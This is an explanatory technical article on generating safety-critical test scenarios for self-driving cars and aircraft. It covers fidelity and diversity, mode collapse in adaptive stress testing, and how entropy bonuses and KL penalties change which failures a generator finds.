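# Fidelity and diversity in generated safety-critical scenarios: why generators collapse onto a few failures, and what entropy terms and distribution constraints do about it

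## What is a safety-critical scenario, and what do fidelity and diversity mean?

Safety-critical scenario generation is a way to test automated systems. Engineers write or train a second program that constructs difficult situations for the system, run them in a simulator, and study the ones that end badly. Most of the work concerns self-driving cars and aircraft systems, such as collision avoidance. Researchers also apply the method to language models, where the situation is a prompt or a conversation. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 91 studies, describes scenario-based testing as widely adopted but counts obtaining scenarios that are both realistic and critical among its main difficulties.

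The usefulness of a set of such scenarios depends largely on two properties. *Fidelity*, or realism, is how well the generated scenarios match what can and does happen in operation. *Diversity* is how much they differ from one another.

### One street crossing

For example, suppose a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h. A delivery van is stopped at the kerb just before the crossing, and behind it a girl is about to follow a ball into the road. The car's software is the *system under test*, the system whose failures the engineers are trying to find.

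A *scenario* is one complete test situation. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divides it into the static surroundings (road shape, signs, lights), the starting condition of everything that moves, and how those things behave over time. Here that means the positions of the van and the girl, and the path that she and every other road user take from second to second. In simulation, a scenario often also includes the error in each sensor reading. Ding and colleagues also use a child running after a ball as their example of a *safety-critical* scenario. The car has very little time to react, a small mistake can do grave harm, and ordinary driving hardly ever produces the situation.

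A *failure* is a run in which the system breaks a safety requirement. A collision with the girl counts. Other requirements need exact wording, such as the aviation rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment, which *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) writes out formally. Some requirements cannot be worded exactly. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) describes a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it, and argues that whether this was "correct" depends on how much it endangered people nearby. Testers therefore tend to compute a number for each run, such as the smallest distance or the shortest time to collision, and count a failure when the number crosses a threshold. A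 search program can also use this number to distinguish a near miss from an uneventful pass.

That search program is called the *adversarial generator*. Engineers train it, or run it as a search, to produce scenarios in which the system under test fails. At the crossing, it might control when the girl steps out, how fast she moves, and the noise in the car's camera. It usually treats the car's software as a black box, submitting a scenario and receiving the outcome without seeing the code. Corso and colleagues consider this often the only feasible option for large systems, because methods that prove safety under every possible disturbance are hard to scale to them.

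### Why engineers do not wait for failures to happen

Fatal failures are too rare to wait for. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They estimated that this would take the test fleets of the time tens and sometimes hundreds of years.

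According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a November 2026 release from the US road-safety agency, there were an estimated 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in the first half of the year. At that rate, a fleet would need to drive about 294 million miles without a single death before its makers could say, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no deadlier than average traffic. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Average traffic would have produced about 2.8 deaths over that distance. Road driving has therefore begun to provide evidence about deaths, but only after years of service, and it provides none about a software version that has not yet been driven on the road.

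Plain random simulation is safer but can also be slow. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) tested the control program of a simulated lunar lander by adding random noise to its sensor readings and counting every touchdown outside the pad as a failure. The 2 billion random simulations took 520 days of sampling time and gave an estimated failure probability of 5.6 in 10 million, or one failure in about 1.8 million runs. The simulator was simple and completed dozens of runs per second. A driving simulator that took one minute per run would need more than three years to produce one failure that rare.

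Rarity also makes learning harder. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, consider a neural network trained on data in which only one example in a million carries information about safety. Under an independence assumption that they think is reasonable early in training, the learning signal has at least a million times the variance when computed from all the data as when computed from the informative examples alone, because the ordinary examples add almost nothing but noise.

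### Nominal and failure distributions

To say what a good set of failures would look like, testers need a description of ordinary operation. The *nominal distribution*, written p(x), gives the probability of each scenario x when nobody is trying to cause trouble. Corso and colleagues note that engineers can build it from expert knowledge or learn it from data. The *failure distribution*, written p*(x), is the nominal distribution restricted to scenarios that end in failure and rescaled to sum to one:

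p*(x) = p(x) · 1[x ends in failure] / μ

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The divisor μ is the total probability of failure.

Suppose the car fails at the crossing in three ways. In every million passes, it hits 6 children hidden by the van, 3 pedestrians the camera lost in low sun, and 1 pedestrian who turned back halfway across. Then μ is 10 in a million, and the failure distribution assigns 60, 30 and 10 percent to the three kinds of failure. Each kind is a *failure mode*, a group of failures with a common cause or shape. Real systems don't come with such a list, and *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes computing μ exactly as intractable, because scenarios have many dimensions and the systems are complex.

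A generator produces scenarios from its own distribution, written q(x). *Mode collapse* occurs when q(x) concentrates on one or a few failure modes although others exist, and it is common when the generator optimises only for failure. *Coverage* is the share of a known or defined range of failures that a test suite reaches. A suite containing only van failures covers one of the three modes at the crossing.

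Two quantities from information theory describe these distributions. *Entropy* measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H(q) = −Σ q(x) log₂ q(x)

If we leave out the turning-back pedestrian, a generator that produces van failures and low-sun failures equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. A 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and producing only van failures gives an entropy of zero. An *entropy bonus* is a term in the training objective that rewards the generator for spreading its probability across outcomes.

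*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution lies from another:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / p(x)]

Suppose that half of the true failures are van failures and half are low-sun failures, but 90 percent of the failures the generator produces are van failures. The divergence of the generator's distribution q from the true distribution p*, written D(q‖p*), is then 0.53 bits, while D(p*‖q) is 0.74 bits. If the generator never produces a low-sun failure, D(q‖p*) is only 1 bit, but D(p*‖q) is infinite. They differ because D(q‖p*) averages over the scenarios the generator produces, while D(p*‖q) averages over all the failures that exist, including those the generator misses.

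Engineers often use KL divergence as a penalty to keep a generator near a *reference model*, a model of ordinary behaviour such as one that imitates recorded traffic.

### Layers of fidelity

Researchers use the word fidelity for at least three requirements, each stricter than the one before.

*Physical possibility* rules out a girl who appears in the middle of the lane from nowhere or accelerates to 40 km/h in a single stride. Simulators enforce much of this through their equations of motion. Simulated sensor data must be physically possible too, because an image that no real camera could record may make the software fail for reasons that never arise on a street.

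*Behavioural plausibility* concerns which of the things people physically could do they actually do. A pedestrian could wait behind the van for a minute, leap out at the worst instant and then follow the car as it swerves. This is physically possible, but pedestrians do not behave like this. Traffic rules are a poor substitute for plausibility, because real pedestrians break them every day and a test that excluded every offence would exclude the girl with the ball.

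*Realistic frequency* is a property of the whole set. Every scenario in a suite may be believable, but if nine in ten of its failures involve low sun, the suite misrepresents the crossing, where low sun accounts for three in ten failures.

Papers differ on which layer of fidelity they mean. Ding and colleagues require that a scenario have a chance of happening in real traffic, which covers possibility and plausibility. Delecki and colleagues assess fidelity as similarity to the true failure distribution, which concerns frequency. Even this demanding standard depends on p(x), so a generator can reproduce p*(x) exactly and still be unrealistic if p(x) misrepresents real traffic. This risk is greatest for rare behaviour. Liu and Feng put the probability of safety-critical behaviour by other road users at around one in a million, so a modelling error that is tiny in absolute terms can exceed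 the probability itself.

### Layers of diversity

Diversity also has layers, and a suite can score well on one and badly on the next.

*Input diversity* means that the numbers fed to the simulator differ, which is easy to achieve. One of the systems that Delecki and colleagues tested is the automatic ground collision avoidance of an F-16 fighter, with noise on six sensor readings over 200 time steps, so each scenario consists of 1,200 numbers. Two scenarios can differ in every one of these numbers while the aircraft hits the ground in the same way.

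*Trajectory diversity* means that the events in the simulation differ. In another test by Delecki and colleagues, a controller balances an upright pendulum against random pushes. The pendulum can fall left or right, which they count as two failure modes.

*Diversity of causes* means that different faults in the system produce the failures. The other two kinds of diversity don't guarantee it. A pendulum that falls left and one that falls right probably expose the same weakness, a controller that cannot counter a strong push. At the crossing, the car can strike a pedestrian at the same speed and place in two runs for different reasons, once because the camera missed her and once because the planning software predicted that she would wait. An engineer who wants to repair the car cares most about this kind of diversity, but a black-box generator has the least access to it because it cannot inspect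 the code where the cause lies.

A test suite that lacks diversity can still give misleading results after developers fix the failures it found. Ding and colleagues warn that when test scenarios are very similar, developers can over-fit the car to them, tuning it until it passes. The pass rate is then weak evidence of how the car handles other situations.

### Four goals of testing

How much fidelity and diversity a test needs depends on its goal. Corso and colleagues define three goals. *Falsification* looks for any scenario that ends in failure. *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failing scenario with the highest p(x). *Failure probability estimation* computes μ, which matters most for certification. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) contrasts falsification with a fourth goal, which is to draw many samples from the whole failure distribution so that engineers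 see the range of failures and the relative likelihood of each.

| Goal | Answer at the crossing | Fidelity needed | Diversity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find any failure | One collision of any kind | Physical possibility, and plausibility if anyone is to act on the result | None |
| Find the most likely failure | The single collision with the highest p(x) | Correct ranking of failures by likelihood | None in the answer, though the search has to compare modes |
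| Sample the whole range | A set with van, low-sun and turning-back failures at 60, 30 and 10 percent | Realistic frequency | Every mode, in proportion |
| Estimate the probability of failure | 10 in a million | Realistic frequency, at least after correction | Every mode that contributes noticeably to the total |

The single most likely failure does not have to belong to the most common mode. If the van failures are spread over thousands of slightly different paths while the low-sun failures are all very similar, the failure with the highest p(x) may well be a low-sun failure.

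Probability estimation needs diversity even though its answer is one number, because a missing mode makes the estimate too low. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, an introduction to the field, recommends importance sampling for this goal. Testers draw scenarios from a generator that causes failures often, then multiply each failure by p(x)/q(x) to correct for the inflated failure rate. The correction lets the generator depart from realistic frequencies, but it works only on failures that the generator produces. A generator that had collapsed onto the van would lead to an estimate of 6 in a million instead of 10, and the weighted results would not show that anything was missing.

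### How fidelity and diversity conflict

Ding and colleagues define the basic task of scenario generation as choosing the generator's parameters to maximise the average risk score of its scenarios. This objective has no term for p(x) or variety. They add that risk alone is not enough, and that further constraints make the problem much harder.

The crossing example shows why. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second needs about 19 metres to stop. A generator that controls the girl and scores scenarios by risk can send her out when the car is 10 metres away, and a collision is then almost certain however good the car's software is. Such accidents do happen, but this one is not an *attributable failure*, meaning one that a competent reference driver would have avoided in the same scenario. If the score also rises with the speed of impact, further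 search favours scenarios in which the girl waits until the last instant, sprints, and changes direction when the car does. These scenarios are riskier but no longer plausible. Ding and colleagues find this typical of adversarial search, which tends to produce scenarios that violate basic traffic rules.

A reward for variety can do similar damage. Once the generator has used up the ordinary ways to cross a road, the easiest new trajectories to find are zigzags, backward walks and pedestrians who circle the car. The suite gains trajectory diversity, but all these collisions may come from the same late braking.

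Strict fidelity, in turn, can exclude real failures. If the engineers discard every kind of event that occurs less than twice in a million passes, they lose the pedestrian who turns back. Sampling in exact proportion can also miss this case, since a suite of 20 failures drawn from the true failure distribution has a 12 percent chance of not including it. The engineers could instead divide the suite equally among the three failure modes. All three would then appear every time, but the suite would lie 0.35 bits from the failure distribution, and anyone who used it to estimate accident shares would overstate the turning-back cases more than threefold.

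## Why do adversarial generators keep finding the same few failures?

Mode collapse is well documented in *adaptive stress testing*, which uses reinforcement learning to search a simulator for likely failures. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its choices to increase that reward. The repetition comes partly from the goal engineers set and partly from how the program learns.

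### How adaptive stress testing works

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set up the search as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. At the street crossing, it would run as follows:

1. The simulator starts from a fixed situation, with the car, the van and the girl in their places.
2. The generator chooses a *disturbance* for the next time step, such as an acceleration for the girl and an error for each sensor reading.
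3. The simulator moves everything forward by one step, and the car's software reacts.
4. The generator receives a reward. The cycle repeats until the car fails or time runs out.

A scenario x is then a sequence of disturbances x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. The reward has three cases:

- R = R_E if the run ends in a failure, where R_E is a fixed bonus
- R = −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the *miss distance*, a measure of how close the run came to one
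- R = log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every earlier step, where p(xₜ | sₜ) is the ordinary probability of disturbance xₜ in situation sₜ

The logarithm turns the product of the disturbances' probabilities into a sum of rewards. If three disturbances have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 0.01, and their logarithms add up to log 0.01. The total reward of a failing run is therefore R_E + log p(x), so the failing run with the highest reward is the most probable one.

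Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, use a version with a reward of zero for a failure and a large penalty for a run without one, so even a very unlikely failure scores better than any safe run. In a crosswalk test in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019), a run without a collision lost at least 100,000 points, while the most likely collision they found lost about 92.

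The method's stated goal is most-likely failure analysis, which has a single scenario as its answer, barring exact ties. A generator that always produces that scenario has solved the problem perfectly, with zero entropy. Lee and colleagues write that once the search has found a failure, all further effort goes into raising its likelihood.

Searching for the most likely failure is sensible for some purposes. Koren and colleagues point out that its likelihood is an upper limit for all other failures, and that it can reveal a weakness engineers should fix. They also warn that the search is "susceptible to local convergence", so it may settle on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall.

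Many adaptive stress tests use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows a tree of possible disturbance sequences. At each branch, the program favours disturbances that have led to high rewards, with a bonus for those it has tried less often. It then completes the run with random disturbances and updates its estimates. The bonus makes the program try more alternatives before it concentrates on one path, but the version by Lee and colleagues still returns only the best path.

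They used it to test a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They ran a separate search of 2,000 iterations from each of 100 starting situations, and 18 of the searches returned a near mid-air collision. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to a warning. In others, an aircraft was turning or climbing unusually fast. This variety came from the different starting situations, since each search returned only one path.

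### The 2019 experiments with cars and pedestrians

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, examined what happens when engineers ask for many failures from one starting situation. They simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk, with a pedestrian setting off from each side of the road. The lead car started 20 metres before the crosswalk at 40 km/h, and the second car followed 17 metres behind at 45 km/h. Both cars used a simple driving rule for staying in lane at a safe distance from whatever was ahead. A failure occurred when the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the second car.

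The generator controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the cars' sensors. Following the pattern above, the reward penalised a run without a failure by 10,000, plus 1,000 for every metre between car and pedestrian at the end. For likelihood, the team used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from the average in units of its usual variation.

One study used Monte Carlo tree search to look for 25 failures. With the ordinary reward, all 25 were the same kind of failure, in which the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved too close to it. The car could not have avoided this, so none of the failures was its fault.

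This result is unsurprising because the reward has no term for how well the car drove, and the generator controls the pedestrian directly. Walking the pedestrian into a stationary car probably takes fewer unusual disturbances than distorting the car's sensor readings for long enough to cause a driving error.

The team then changed the reward to favour failures that differed from those already found. They divided the path of each road user into n segments and replaced each segment with its centre point c. The *trajectory dissimilarity* of two paths τ₁ and τ₂ is the average distance between matching centre points:

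D(τ₁, τ₂) = (1/n) · Σ ‖c₁ⁱ − c₂ⁱ‖

If two paths have three segments each, and the matching points lie 1, 2 and 3 metres apart, the dissimilarity is 2 metres. On reaching a failure, the generator now received

(γ/μ) · Σ D(τ, τᵢ)

instead of zero. The sum runs over the μ highest-scoring failures found so far, up to a limit set by the user, and γ controls how much dissimilarity counts. With the same number of search iterations, the results changed as follows:

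| Kind of failure | Ordinary reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Lead car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the lead car | 0 | 6 |

With the new reward, ten of the 25 failures might point to a weakness in the driving rule, compared with none under the old reward. The other 15 were still of the original kind. The formula rewards only trajectory diversity, and a pedestrian can approach a stopped car along many paths. The comparison also used just one set of 25 failures for each reward, in one simple simulation.

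In a second experiment, Corso and colleagues made the reward depend on whether the car was at fault. They used *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a set of formal driving rules. The rules set a minimum safe distance between two road users, based on their speeds, reaction times and braking abilities, and specify how each must respond once the distance becomes unsafe. A collision counted as a failure only if the car broke these rules in more than a set fraction of time steps.

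This test had one car and one pedestrian, and it used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which trains a neural network while limiting how much its behaviour can change in each update. The team drew 1,000 disturbance sequences from each trained generator and kept those that ended in a collision. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the fault reward, the car broke the rules at some point in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the time steps. In one example, sensor errors caused the car not to stop for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

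The fault reward made the failures more useful to engineers, but it has no term for variety, so a generator could satisfy it by repeating the same sensor error. The team left combining the two rewards to future work. Unavoidable collisions also remain a problem in newer generators. According to *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), methods based on optimisation, reinforcement learning and generative models are still mainly designed to maximise the probability of a collision, and cars trained on the resulting unsolvable scenarios become worse at ordinary driving.

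### The feedback loop

If all failures earn the same reward, a generator that produces two kinds equally often earns as much as one that produces only the first kind. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that, for any task with a pass-or-fail reward, every way of dividing probability among the successful outcomes (here, the failures) is optimal. The objective favors neither collapse nor variety, so the outcome depends on the training process.

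Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how training can break the tie. They consider a very simple generator that keeps a score zᵢ for each possible outcome and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* formula:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zₖ)

Training follows *gradient flow*, an idealised process that changes the scores continuously in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. There is no sampling error. The derivation has three steps:

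1. The expected reward is r̄ = Σ pₖ rₖ. The *advantage* of outcome i is aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.
2. Differentiating the expected reward with respect to zᵢ gives pᵢ aᵢ, so each score changes at this rate.
3. Under softmax, log(pᵢ/pⱼ) equals zᵢ − zⱼ. The log-ratio of two outcomes therefore changes at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

The factor pᵢ creates the feedback loop. A generator learns only from its own runs, so an outcome that occurs in 6 percent of them supplies 6 percent of its training samples. Common outcomes receive larger updates, which make them more common.

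Suppose the generator produces van failures with probability 0.06, low-sun failures with probability 0.04 and harmless runs with probability 0.90. Failures receive a reward of 1 and harmless runs receive 0. The average reward is 0.10, so both kinds of failure have an advantage of 0.90. The log-ratio of van to low-sun failures grows at a rate of 0.06 × 0.90 − 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.018, so van failures become more common relative to low-sun failures even though both receive the same reward.

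The loop can even shift towards the failure with the lower reward for a while. If low-sun failures earned 1.2 instead of 1, the log-ratio would still move towards the van failures at a rate of about 0.010, because their larger share outweighs their lower reward.

### How quickly does one failure take over?

In the example, the log-ratio between outcomes changes more slowly as training succeeds, because each failure's advantage shrinks. When harmless runs have fallen to 1 percent, the average reward is 0.99, and each failure has an advantage of only 0.01. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable, but exponential growth would follow if the log-ratio kept changing at a constant or rising rate.

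Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, studied the same equations and found a quantity that makes it possible to calculate the whole course of the example. For two outcomes with equal rewards, the difference between e^(−zᵢ) and e^(−zⱼ) never changes. Starting from the probabilities above, this gives the following values, with time in the units of the idealised process:

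| Harmless runs | Van failures per low-sun failure | Rate of change of the log-ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 0.096 | 9 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 0.057 | 17 |
| 1% | 12 | 0.008 | about 70 |

The drift speeds up about fivefold while the generator is learning to cause failures, then slows once few harmless runs remain. In the long run, the ratio grows roughly with the square root of time. It reaches 100 only after about 4,000 time units, so the claim of exponential divergence is wrong for this case.

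The slow finish is typical of this kind of training. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, when one outcome is best, the gap between the expected reward and its maximum shrinks no faster than 1/t. The share of harmless runs in the example also eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, and the force that separates the two failures weakens with it.

The drift never reverses, however. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that among equally good outcomes, the ratio of a more common one to a rarer one always increases. They left open whether one outcome eventually has all the probability. In the crossing example, one does. The rates pᵢ aᵢ sum to zero, so the sum of the three scores stays constant. As the score for harmless runs falls without limit, the score of at least one failure must rise without limit, and the fixed difference described above keeps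 the low-sun failures from rising along with the van failures.

They also proved that every outcome with less than the maximum reward eventually disappears. This corrects another claim by Sinha and colleagues, that the starting values of pᵢ aᵢ determine which outcome the generator collapses onto. If the reward for low-sun failures is 1.2, the van failures lead at first but eventually disappear, provided training continues long enough and the generator keeps sampling the rarer failure.

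The result also depends on the training algorithm. Barzdukas and colleagues show that equally good outcomes keep their original ratio under the *natural gradient*, a method that measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the scores. With this method, there would still be 1.5 van failures for every low-sun failure throughout training. Sinha and colleagues say in their abstract that the log-ratio changes in line with the difference in rewards, whatever the algorithm. That would mean no drift between equal failures, which is correct for the natural gradient but contradicts their own theorem.

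Other algorithms strengthen the drift. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which developers mostly use to train language models, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in a batch. In the last row of the table, this would make the drift about ten times as fast. The theorem shows that ordinary softmax training favours outcomes that are already common, but not that every generator collapses quickly or that every algorithm causes collapse. As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which cancels the factor pᵢ by dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome.

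### Other causes of collapse

A likely explanation for the 25 identical failures in the 2019 crosswalk test is that the reward ranked failures that were nearly equal. A small change to the most likely failure usually produces another that is almost as likely, so the 25 highest-scoring failures can all be variations of one event, even if a different kind of failure ranks just below them. The feedback loop cannot explain this result, because Monte Carlo tree search does not train a softmax generator by gradient.

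Small differences in reward also matter in gradient training. Suppose one failing scenario is 10 percent more likely than another, so its total reward is about 0.1 higher. In the failure distribution, the two would have relative shares of 52 and 48 percent, but a generator that maximises expected reward should produce the first one every time. Under the natural gradient, the log-ratio of their probabilities under the generator grows by a constant 0.1 per unit of time, so the ratio itself grows exponentially. This case is relevant to stress testing because TRPO takes steps close to the natural gradient and a reward based on likelihood rarely gives two failures exactly the same value.

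*Early luck* can decide which failure a generator settles on when the failures are equal. A generator learns from a limited batch of runs, so one kind of failure may appear more often in the first batches by chance. Lochab and colleagues tested this with a softmax generator that had 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They started the three at equal probability and trained the generator with GRPO for 300 steps, five times over. One of the three came to dominate in every training run. The first output dominated three runs, and the other two dominated one each. When they gave one output a head start, even a mild one, it dominated all five runs.

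A generator can permanently lose a type of failure by chance, because it learns nothing from failures it does not sample. If low-sun failures have fallen to 1 percent of runs and each batch contains 16 runs, about 85 percent of batches include no low-sun failure. In these batches, updates that favour other failures reduce the low-sun share further. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this to genetic drift, in which a gene variant can disappear from a small population by chance. The typical size of the random fluctuations is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves it.

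Researchers disagree about how much of the collapse under GRPO is due to chance. Lochab and colleagues derive a steady average drift towards the more common outcome. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) finds that GRPO's average drift between equally good outcomes is near zero and attributes the collapse to sampling noise. The disagreement resembles the difference between the ordinary and the natural gradient. Both analyses agree that GRPO does nothing to bring back a rare outcome.

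A generator may also be too simple to represent several failures at once. Koren and Kochenderfer's generator chooses each disturbance from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with a single peak. Suppose that the car fails if the pedestrian speeds up or slows down at 0.9 to 1.1 metres per second squared, but not if she walks steadily. A bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 covers both failures but produces one or the other in only about 10 percent of runs. A curve centred on one of the failures, with a standard deviation of 0.05, produces that failure in about 95 percent of runs. Training for a high failure rate therefore favours the narrow curve, which almost never produces the other failure.

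This limit is less strict over a whole scenario. The network used by Koren and Kochenderfer receives its previous disturbance as an input, so a small random difference in the first step could in principle lead to two quite different paths. They also trained it on a range of starting positions and speeds. They divided this range into 32 regions and found collisions in all of them, but did not report how many different kinds of collision they found.

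The training objective and the shape of the generator's distribution can combine to narrow what it produces. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) relates this type of training to minimising D(q‖p), the KL divergence that averages over the generator's outputs. Missing a mode adds little to this divergence, so a single-peaked generator does better by fitting one mode closely than by stretching across two. The paper also describes image generators whose random noise has a fixed spread. Their measured entropy stays constant during training while their images become increasingly alike.

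Finally, *the system under test usually stays fixed* during the search, and it may have one weakness that is much easier to find than the others. Suppose 1 in 50 random runs at the crossing produces a van failure and 1 in 5,000 produces a low-sun failure. The first 500 runs will produce about ten van failures and probably no low-sun failure. The generator can then keep getting reward by repeating the van failure, because nobody repairs the car while the search is running.

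*SPHINX* (2026), a paper on generating driving scenarios, adds that a reward based only on outcomes cannot distinguish between different weaknesses, so generators trained with one may settle on a narrow family of failures that are easy to optimise for. Such a generator is also specific to one driving system. According to *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), scenarios that defeat one system may not challenge another, so engineers have to retrain the generator for each new system.

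### Comparison with generative adversarial networks

The term *mode collapse* comes from research on *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), an early method for producing realistic images. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Sinha and colleagues note that GAN generators often cover only a few of the modes in the real data. For example, a generator trained on handwritten digits may produce convincing ones and sevens but hardly any fours. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes the narrowing of outcomes in reinforcement learning as an analogous failure.

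In both GANs and adaptive stress testing, a generator can score well by repeating something that works. But a GAN is trained to match a collection of real images, and in theory it reaches its ideal equilibrium only when the generator reproduces their full distribution, so collapse means that training has failed. The goal of adaptive stress testing is to find the most likely failure, and a generator that keeps repeating that failure has met it.

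A GAN's generator also faces an opponent that keeps learning. If the generator produces only sevens, the discriminator can learn to classify sevens as fake, which pushes the generator towards other digits. The generator then often jumps from one digit to another without ever covering them all. A car's software does not adapt during an ordinary stress test, so the same collision keeps earning the same reward.

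## How much diversity does an entropy bonus restore?

Engineers who want more variety from a generator can change its objective. Ding and colleagues suggested adding the entropy of the generator's distribution. The generator then maximises

J(q) = Σ q(x) R(x) + T · H(q)

Here R(x) is the total reward of scenario x, and T is the *temperature*, the weight of the entropy bonus. A generator that always produces the highest-reward failure gets the maximum reward but no bonus. If it spreads its probability over other scenarios, the bonus increases but the average reward falls.

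### The optimum at each temperature

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds the best compromise by rewriting the objective as a KL divergence. The derivation uses natural logarithms, which only changes the unit of entropy.

1. Define a target distribution g(x) = exp(R(x)/T) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(R(x)/T) over all scenarios.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives R(x) = T log g(x) + T log Z.
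3. Substitute this into the objective, which becomes J(q) = T log Z − T · D(q‖g).

The first term does not depend on the generator. The divergence D(q‖g) is never negative and equals zero only when q and g are the same, so the optimum is q = g, where each scenario's probability is proportional to exp(R(x)/T).

As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the scenario with the highest reward. Li and colleagues treat ordinary training without a bonus as this limit. As the temperature rises, the distribution approaches a uniform one over all scenarios, including the harmless ones.

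Suppose a generator can produce four failures, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and 1,000 harmless scenarios with a reward of 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the failures have weights of about 22,026, 8,103, 2,981 and 148, while each harmless scenario has a weight of 1. The failures have 33,259 of the total weight of 34,259, so they make up 97 percent of runs. We can measure their variety by the exponential of the entropy among the failures. This *effective number* of failure kinds is 4 if all four are equally common and 1 if only one ever appears.

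| Temperature | Runs that fail | Effective number of failure kinds | Runs per appearance of the failure with reward 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 1.6 | 25,400 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 2.4 | 231 |
| 0.15 | 59% | 2.8 | 86 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 3.1 | 107 |
| 1.0 | 0.9% | 3.9 | 612 |

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.7 effective kinds of failure but reduces the number of failures by about three quarters. At 1.0 the four failures are almost equally common, but more than 99 percent of runs are harmless, and picking scenarios at random would do nearly as well. A team that pays for every simulation and wants to see the weakest failure should choose a temperature near 0.15, because lower temperatures produce more of the stronger failures and higher ones produce more harmless runs.

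The trade-off between diversity and failure rate is this steep partly because one temperature sets both how much more likely failures are than harmless runs and how evenly runs are spread among the failures. Engineers can separate the two by adding a constant to the reward of every failure. With one extra point per failure, 98 percent of runs at a temperature of 0.2 would fail, and there would still be 3.1 effective kinds of failure. The heavy penalty for runs without a failure in adaptive stress testing has the same effect. However, a larger reward for failing makes the entropy bonus relatively weaker while the generator is still learning to cause failures, which is when one failure can become more likely than the others.

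### Replacing entropy with a reference model

Entropy counts all scenarios alike. A pedestrian who zigzags across the road adds as much to it as one who walks. Engineers can instead penalise the generator for leaving a reference model p₀(x), such as a learned traffic model:

J(q) = Σ q(x) R(x) − β · D(q‖p₀)

The optimum is now proportional to p₀(x) exp(R(x)/β), by the same three steps with this expression in place of exp(R(x)/T). If p₀ is uniform over N scenarios, D(q‖p₀) equals log N − H(q), so the penalty is equivalent to the plain entropy bonus up to a constant, with β as the temperature.

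GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026, also derive the optimum when engineers use both terms. It is proportional to

p₀(x)^(β/(β+T)) · exp(R(x)/(β+T))

An entropy bonus reduces the imbalance between failure types that the generator inherits from the reference model. Suppose the reference model produces one type of failure six times as often as another and both earn the same reward. With the KL penalty alone, the optimal generator keeps the ratio of 6 to 1. If the entropy bonus and the KL penalty have equal weights, the ratio falls to the square root of 6, or about 2.4 to 1.

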